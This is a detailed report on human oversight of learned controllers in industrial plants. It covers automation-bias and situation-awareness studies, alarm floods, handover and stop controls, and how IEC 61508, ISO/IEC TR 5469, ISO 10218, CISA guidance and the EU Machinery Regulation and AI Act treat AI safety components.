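Experiments can test Bainbridge's claim by giving people different amounts of automation and then making the automation fail. They often measure *situation awareness*, which is knowing the system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next.

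Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the results of their earlier meta-analysis of 18 such studies. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which are 1 if every increase in automation raises a measure and −1 if every increase lowers it:

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
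|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped operators while it worked, but they performed worse when they had to return to manual control. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The studies also disagreed about awareness, with four finding no effect and two finding an improvement. In a simulated robot-arm task studied by Li, Wickens and colleagues, more automation consistently improved routine performance and reduced awareness.

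The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but there seem to have been only two of them. A learned controller that writes setpoints is well past this boundary.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used a full-scope nuclear simulator to test whether more automation makes expert operators worse at handling a failure. A computerised procedure system gave the crews different degrees of help. More automation did not make them worse, and it improved their awareness by the researchers' own measure. In a separate reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that laboratory results may not predict what happens in complex plants, because these differ in kind from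 simple systems.

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a valve and not in the procedure system, which kept working. They add that awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

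The objection about the valve matters most here. The nuclear experiment suggests that good automation can help a crew deal with a broken component, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself is faulty, which is what worries anyone supervising a learned controller. The 18 laboratory studies tested that case more directly, but mostly with students. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real plants.

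Driving provides some related evidence. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers lose awareness if they turn to other tasks while the car drives. A control-room operator with paperwork to do is more like these drivers than like those who keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed.

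### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. It reports 47 participants, but its groups, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. All the participants were students rather than working operators.

Each participant dealt with three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. Low pressure in the tank can let in air and create a flammable mixture. The third fault affected cooling, threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms.

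Both groups had procedures on screen, and the AI group also had a suggestion box. A probabilistic model looked for the likely fault, sometimes before any alarm, and displayed only the steps that applied. An RL policy then supplied an exact setting for the participant to enter. If that setting fell outside the probabilistic model's range of reasonable values, the box showed only the range.

| Measure | AI group compared with the other group |
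|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Accuracy in following the procedure | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness scores | Lower |
| Severity of the outcome | About the same |

The 2024 paper contradicts itself on two of its main findings. Its abstract says that awareness increased, but its results section says that it fell. The results section also says that the group without AI performed better overall, while the discussion says that the AI group did. The later journal version by Abbas and colleagues reports that the AI group performed better but had lower awareness.

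The loss of awareness may partly reflect how it was measured. One of the two scores is the attention the task demanded minus the attention people had available. Making the task easier lowers this score even if people understand the plant just as well. In the usual version of the questionnaire, a lower difference counts as better awareness. The eye-tracking data are more suggestive, because participants with AI support looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures.

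The experiment did not test wrong advice, because the researchers designed it so that the RL suggestions were the best available. Even good advice was hard to use in the overheating scenario, because the recommended setting kept changing abruptly and a person typing in values could not follow it as a controller could have.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator and probably some of the same participants, so its results are not independent confirmation. The researchers divided 92 students and staff into four groups and analysed data from 87. The first group had basic displays, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third had those alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice.

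For the two tank faults, participants with AI advice reacted and recovered significantly faster than those with only sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. In the overheating scenario, the only significant difference was that participants with AI advice acknowledged more alarms. Sorting the alarms reduced errors in that scenario (p = 0.034), but this was one of 31 tests comparing the same two groups, and chance alone would probably produce one or two such results. The evidence that AI advice increased speed in the simpler tank scenarios is much stronger. The results suggest that this kind of advice is least helpful in complex scenarios, where operators need the most help.

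### Following wrong advice

It is hard to find experiments from 2025 and 2026 that give wrong AI advice to process operators, building managers or robot supervisors, so the closest evidence comes from other jobs. Relying too much on automated output is usually called *automation bias*. It includes following wrong advice and missing a problem because the automation didn't report it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 cases give a bias rate of about 7 per cent, but the rate must have been higher among assessments with wrong advice, because the 560 also include those with correct advice.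 Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public were both more likely to discount correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. Automation bias rates were 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to report, which is the more likely failure when a controller runs for weeks without raising an alarm.

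Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. All four involved experts doing tasks from their own field, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. Online workers paid by the task have less reason to check advice than an operator whose plant could be damaged.

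The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A plant could apply the first finding by making it as quick to reject a proposal as to approve it.

None of these rates should be applied to a control room, because errors there are much rarer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians used a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers warned them that it could make mistakes. Its error rate of one in four is 2,500 times the rate in the approval example. People who see frequent mistakes have much more reason to keep checking than an operator who has gone four years without a problem.

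If a controller makes one decision every five minutes and errs once in 10,000 decisions, it would take nearly two years to see how operators handled 20 errors. A site could plant false proposals to speed this up, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it.

### Alarm floods and the time to act

A fault often sets off many alarms, because one stopped pump can change the flow, temperature and pressure in several places. Industry guidelines such as EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 treat about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. If each alarm takes two minutes to deal with, the acceptable rate takes up a fifth of the operator's time. Ten alarms in ten minutes would take 20 minutes to handle, so the operator falls behind. At Milford Haven, the operators received 275 alarms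 in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) links this kind of overload to decision fatigue and greater reliance on mental shortcuts. An overloaded operator may therefore be more inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests, just when the plant is in a state that the AI's training data may not cover.

Whether a person can help at all depends on how fast the fault develops. The operator has enough time only if

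$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{respond}}\le\frac{\text{limit}-\text{alarm level}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

The last term on the left is the time the equipment takes to respond. Suppose an alarm in a server room sounds at 27 °C and the computers must stay below 35 °C. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, six to find the cause and three to restart the cooling, and the air keeps warming for another two, which makes 12 minutes in total. If the room warms by half a degree a minute, it takes 16 minutes to reach 35 °C. If it warms by two degrees a minute, it takes only four, and training cannot make the operator fast enough.

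Even the slower fault leaves little time for an operator who has not been following the room and needs the 15 to 30 minutes that manual operators allowed themselves. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If no such response was possible and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

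A good controller can also hide a fault until the operator has little time left to respond. Suppose a cooling system slowly loses performance and the controller compensates by opening a valve one percentage point every ten minutes. If the valve starts half open, the temperature will look normal for more than eight hours. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature will start to rise, with no cooling in reserve. An alarm on unusual valve movement would give the operator most of those eight hours to act. Bainbridge recommended such monitoring for conventional controllers, and it requires no knowledge of how a learned policy works.

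### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation could help an operator see that a controller is wrong about the plant. In the journal version of the formaldehyde study, participants who found the AI easier to understand also had higher awareness scores. This is only a correlation, and people who understood the plant better may have found the AI's advice easier to follow.

A wrong explanation could make a bad decision look reasonable. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines well-formed but wrong explanations from a language model. It assumes that they would mislead an operator but does not test this, and suggests that a study with about ten participants would be a useful start. Until someone runs that study, an LLM supervisor's written rationale is better treated as something to check against the plant than as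 a safeguard.

Bainbridge also argued that displays which make everything obvious may teach operators little about the process, because people remember information better if they have had to think about it. Such displays could help operators respond quickly but leave them less prepared for a fault the displays don't cover.

Displaying a controller's uncertainty directs the operator's attention to a few decisions. If the controller flagged 1 per cent of its decisions as doubtful, an operator would have about three a day to review instead of 288. This works only if the flagged decisions include the errors. The networks in the Trane trials could agree on a wrong prediction because they had learned from the same records, and an operator who had learned to trust the flag would probably not check the resulting unflagged decision.

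Recent experiments on showing people an AI's confidence have used tasks quite different from plant control. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played six test games with advice from AI agents, and one group also saw how confident the agents were. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), some of the 290 participants saw explanations and uncertainty cues while they judged whether a theme was present. A closer example is the suggestion box in the formaldehyde plant, which replaced a doubtful setting with a range, but the researchers didn't test that feature separately.

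### Practice by hand and in simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The loss of efficiency can be small. If ENEOS operators did this for half an hour in each 12-hour shift, the 40 per cent steam saving would fall to about 38 per cent. They would stay practised at adjusting the valves and begin each shift with a better understanding of the column's state.

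Keeping part of the task manual may also help people stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled weapon release themselves than when everything was automated. This is only loosely comparable to supervising a plant, because a pilot's task lasts minutes and a plant runs for years.

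Manual sessions would normally take place in calm conditions, so they maintain basic control skills but give little practice with faults. Some processes are also hard to run by hand. An operator cannot set 104 hotel valves every five minutes, for example, so the best practice operators can get there may be running the conventional fallback controller.

Operators can practise handling faults on a simulator. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator was enough to teach how a process behaves, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so she wrote that training must teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

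For a learned controller, the drills should include errors by the controller, such as a drifting target or a sensor that reads two degrees high. A drill goes out of date if the policy changes every night. None of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants practice with failures beforehand. The drop in performance they found may therefore be larger than a well-trained crew would show, though the experiments did not test this.

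### Handover and the stop control

When a controller suddenly hands back control, the operator has to take over without an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. In a staged handover, the automation would hold the plant steady while the operator reviewed recent trends, then hand over one control loop at a time. Bainbridge cites research showing that people need time to move from monitoring to controlling even when they choose when to switch.

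Abbas and colleagues propose a model that could help systems intervene earlier. Using process data, alarms and participants' actions, it predicted with 95.8 per cent accuracy who would fail in the alarm flood, often well in advance. The prediction could prompt a request for help or, with the operator's agreement, start an automated recovery. They tested the prediction on data from their students but did not test whether acting on it would have prevented any failures.

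Staged handover cannot help with a fault that leaves only four minutes to respond. It also requires a safe state to wait in, and the last accepted settings may not provide one. Rosenthal's guard held the column at targets that had already drifted. A fixed rule or the conventional controller might work better during the wait, if engineers have checked that it can handle the disturbance.

A stop control requires less of the operator, who only has to recognise that something is wrong, not work out why. But operators also need to feel free to use it. If a fault develops quickly, telephoning a colleague for permission, as ENEOS's operators did, could use up the time available.

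Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. If operators discount good advice more often than they follow bad advice, as people did in *What is Human in Judgment?*, an easy stop control will lose some of the savings from automation. That loss is usually acceptable when the controller cools an office, provided that the fallback works. Where stopping the equipment is dangerous, the control should switch to a tested fallback and leave the equipment running.

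### Conventional automation and human error

Defenders of learned controllers can fairly reply that none of this is new. Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, and most of the experiments in the meta-analysis did not involve machine learning. An operator who has watched PID loops for ten years is also out of practice, so a company that accepts this risk with conventional controllers needs a reason to reject it with learned ones.

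Learned controllers differ from conventional ones in degree. Engineers can read a conventional controller's rules and tell the operator what it will do, whereas ENEOS's operators saw the AI move valves in ways they had never thought of. A policy that retrains can also change after the operator has learned what to expect from it. A learned controller may also take over the jobs that conventional control could not do, which were the operators' remaining source of practice.

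Operators also make mistakes. HSE usually assumes that they fail to respond correctly one time in ten. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a decision aid for nuclear plants reduced errors by 25 per cent. Removing the AI could therefore cause more errors than it prevents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues, however, that the variability engineers try to remove from human work also makes procedures and automation work in practice. For example, a person can notice a smell, telephone a colleague or try something that isn't in the manual.

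Even an operator who misses many errors can make a system more reliable than the controller alone, which is the comparison that matters. If the controller makes one error about every 35 days and the operator catches 90 per cent of them, one gets through about every 347 days. If the operator catches half, one gets through about every 69 days.

But the benefit depends on the operator and the controller making different mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty temperature sensor, the operator will see a normal reading and approve the decision, however alert and well trained they are.

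## What safety standards and laws accept as evidence

The evidence an owner must provide before running a learned controller depends largely on whether the plant's safety system is separate from its control system. If an independent system keeps the plant safe whatever the controller commands, most of the evidence concerns that system. If the learned component itself provides the protection, its manufacturer must show that it almost never fails, and current methods can rarely show this.

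### Controllers outside the safety function

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each would cause an accident without protection, and choose a frequency that the company can tolerate. Independent layers of protection must reduce the estimated frequency to that level. For example, a reactor might overheat once in ten years under ordinary control, while the company tolerates one accident in 2,000 years. The interlock may then fail in at most one of every 200 overheating events, or 0.5 per cent, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

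Under IEC 61511, engineers can credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk when it also acts as a safeguard, for example by cutting the heat when pressure rises. They cannot credit it at all if its own failure made the pressure rise.

A learned controller in the ordinary control layer therefore needs no SIL, but it can still make the risk calculation wrong by triggering the interlock more often than assumed. The interlock in the example was adequate for one demand in ten years. A policy that saves energy by running close to the limit might trip it once a year, which would raise the expected accident rate from once in 2,000 years to once in 200. If demands come more than once a year, IEC 61508 grades the interlock by its dangerous failures per hour instead. An owner testing a learned controller should count how often it trips the interlocks and compare that with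 the rate in the hazard analysis.

### Learned components inside the safety function

Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so a manufacturer can calculate a failure rate for a pressure switch from data on its parts. Software fails when it meets a condition that its developers handled wrongly, and IEC 61508 sets no numerical failure rate for it. Developers instead have to show that they built it properly, by writing down each requirement, tracing it through the design to the code, and recording the reviews and tests that check it. Higher safety integrity levels (SILs) call for more demanding techniques.

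This approach suits a rule such as "stop the reactor at 175 °C", which an engineer can trace to a few lines of code but nobody can trace to particular weights in a neural network. For a vision system, even writing the requirement is a problem, because nobody can define exactly how a person looks to a camera. A collection of labelled images has to serve as the requirement instead, so the requirement omits any case the images don't cover.

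IEC 61508 does not ban AI, although people sometimes read its 2010 edition that way. Its software tables advise against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" from SIL 2 upwards, but that entry refers to AI that corrects faults in a running system. The same tables recommend formal proof and probabilistic testing at those levels, so certificates for learned policies could in principle count as evidence. The statistical certificates available so far allow failures in about 5 per cent of test conditions, which is much too weak for a function that may fail no more than once in a million hours.

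Operating history can also count as evidence if the component stayed the same, ran in similar conditions and had its failures recorded reliably. A policy that retrains every night keeps changing, so it cannot build up such a history.

### Classes of use in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the gap between functional safety and AI. It sorts applications by how close the AI is to the safety function:

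| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A vision system that decides when to stop a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A diagnostic program that looks for failing sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that drafts test cases for an interlock |
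| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser that makes an interlock trip more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | A program that forecasts energy bills |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, which might include a small decision tree that an engineer can read. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. The owner of an opaque controller therefore has a strong reason to improve the separation until the application moves from level C to level D.

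A technical report provides information but sets no requirements for a product to meet. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

### Industrial robots

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots in production cells. It is more explicit than the 2011 edition about how reliable each safety function must be. It also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people and adds cybersecurity requirements.

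ISO 10218 has no separate requirements for learned behaviour. A robot can follow a learned policy as it would a programmed path, provided its safety functions limit its speed and position and stop it when necessary. The installer's risk assessment still has to consider what the policy might do within those limits, since even a slow robot can injure someone by dropping a sharp part.

A humanoid robot is also harder to stop safely than an arm bolted to the floor, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall if a safety function cuts its power. ISO has begun work on a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

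### Advice from cyber agencies

Nine agencies from seven countries published advice on 3 December 2025 about AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The term includes building management systems. The lead authors of *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). They set out four principles:

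- Understand AI, its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
- Consider whether the equipment needs AI at all, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing systems.
- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and continual testing.
- Build oversight and fail-safe mechanisms into the AI and the equipment it affects.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model may drift, losing accuracy when it receives data unlike its training data or when the production process changes. They recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, defining limits for safe behaviour, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. They leave the owner to find those thresholds by methods such as field trials and simulation.

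The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They also recommend having a person step in when safety thresholds or readings from other sensors trigger it, which is more workable for fast controllers than having a person approve every action. Every AI-enabled process should also have a fail-safe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control.

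The advice is blunter for language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Rosenthal's column is roughly consistent with this advice, because a guard with no learned component determines which of the language model's targets are safe.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside software lasting access to the network. This suits a program that predicts maintenance needs, but a cloud controller like Google's has to send commands back in.

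All this advice is voluntary, but an owner can make parts of it binding by writing them into a supplier's contract, for example by requiring the supplier to disclose any sign that the AI may act inappropriately. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

### The EU's machinery rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess six categories of higher-risk machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such a system built in.

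It is debatable whether a network evolves if its weights no longer change after training. Intertek (2025), which tests and certifies products, argues that it does, because learned behaviour matters regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek has a commercial interest in this broad reading, but if networks with fixed weights were excluded, a manufacturer could avoid independent assessment of a badly trained network by freezing it before sale. The European Commission planned to publish an official guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026, and IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, reports that draft chapters dated 18 October are available.

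The regulation also sets design requirements for self-evolving control systems with some autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Learning must not change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard.

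A defined movement space makes sense for a robot arm but is hard to apply to a chiller. The rule about learning is even harder to apply to a policy that retrains in use, because the manufacturer has to vouch for versions that do not exist yet. A fixed limit outside the learned part of the controller would be the most practical way to comply.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep technical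 documentation and logs, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed them for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in critical digital infrastructure.

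The amendment also means that the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's duties on risk, data, oversight, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reports would be especially useful because little public information exists about failures by learned controllers.

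Manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under two laws for the same machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The AI Act's direct duties still apply to lifts and pressure equipment, so a learned safety component in a lift will fall under different rules from one in a robot.

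The European Union also redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's introduction, AI intended solely for performance optimisation has no safety function. This appears to exempt energy optimisers, but one whose mistakes would endanger people can still qualify under the failure criterion. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), written before the amendment became law, give a general method for classifying products because a complete list of high-risk ones would not be feasible.

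Under the AI Act, a system whose type was on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether overnight retraining counts as such a change. If retraining never counts, a controller sold in 2027 could behave quite differently by 2030 and still be exempt.

### Rules outside Europe

Rules written in 2026 specifically for learned controllers are hard to find outside the EU. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) describes a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December with a forum on testing the reliability of industrial AI agents. The forum is a sign of interest in test schemes in China, but it doesn't impose any requirements on factories.

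Japan has had non-binding government guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety since 2020. In the United States, a 1992 process safety rule requires owners of chemical plants with large quantities of hazardous substances to review the safety effects of a change in technology or equipment before making it. Replacing a PID loop with a learned policy would normally need such a review, but the rule predates controllers that update automatically overnight.

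### Two test cases

The rules treat a chiller optimiser behind fixed interlocks very differently from a learned vision system that stops a robot when someone comes near:

| Rule | Chiller optimiser | Vision system |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Outside the safety function | Part of the safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Level C, or D if well separated | Level A1 |
| Machinery Regulation | Probably no independent assessment | Independent assessment |
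| AI Act's definition of a safety component | Not by purpose, but possibly by the effects of failure | Yes, by purpose |
| Advice of December 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The owner of the chiller plant has a fairly easy task. They must show that the interlocks are independent of the optimiser and that the optimiser does not trip them too often, but they do not have to explain the neural network.

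But a chiller's interlocks mainly protect the chiller. They stop it before the water freezes or the refrigerant pressure rises too far, which leaves a clinic that shares the plant without cooling. Even if a court decided that the optimiser's failure endangers patients, the optimiser would be high-risk by the product route only if the product it belongs to needed an independent assessment. The owner could therefore comply with every rule in the table without any evidence about how long the clinic might go without cooling. A separate limit for the clinic, with a fallback tested against it, would close this gap.

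The requirement for the vision system is much harder to meet. Safety functions for robots often have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and nothing else protects them, the system must miss fewer than one approach in ten million. Showing this through tests alone would take about 30 million independent approaches without a miss, by the 3/n rule. At ten approaches an hour, a detector that recognises people 99.9 per cent of the time would miss someone about every 100 hours.

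A second camera protects against a broken lens, but if the same network processes both images, it is a common cause of failure and could miss a person in both, for example if they are crouching or carrying a large box. Slower processing also requires more distance between the person and the robot. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so an extra 0.2 seconds of processing adds 32 centimetres.

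Manufacturers can avoid most of these difficulties by using a conventional laser scanner to stop the robot. The learned system can then slow the robot earlier, when it detects someone approaching, which reduces abrupt stops. If the learned system misses a person, the scanner still stops the robot. This arrangement moves the learned system from level A1 to level C, where the required evidence is much easier to obtain.

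### Are the rules too loose or too strict?

Trade unions think the EU has weakened protection for workers. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, which Ståhl and Romani (2026) wrote for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to detect a person. The driver stops in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. Ståhl and Romani argue that no AI-specific duties will apply to machinery until 2028, and that technical standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

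The unions' argument is partly right. Moving machinery out of the AI Act does not by itself create a gap before August 2028, because the amendment postponed the Act's direct duties until then. The Machinery Regulation will also require independent assessment and records of safety-related decisions from January 2027, which should cover a braking system like the one on the forklift. The unions have a stronger case about what follows, because the AI Act's direct duties will not make up for late or weaker requirements from the Commission.

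Other critics consider the duties excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU overregulates high-risk AI and that the amendment mostly provided extra time. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives have asked to delay the machinery requirements for self-evolving control systems because the standards manufacturers need are late. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, finds the same split over the EU's wider deregulation, which industry calls too slow and digital-rights groups say goes too far.

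The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A manufacturer that submits a vision system in early 2027 will therefore have to agree with the assessor on how much testing is enough, and another assessor might demand more.

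Delays in standards are a good reason to postpone paperwork, but a weaker reason to rely on a learned system alone to stop a robot, because the manufacturer can use a laser scanner in the meantime. Requiring the same evidence for the chiller optimiser as for the vision system would cost a great deal and add little to the protection the interlocks already give.
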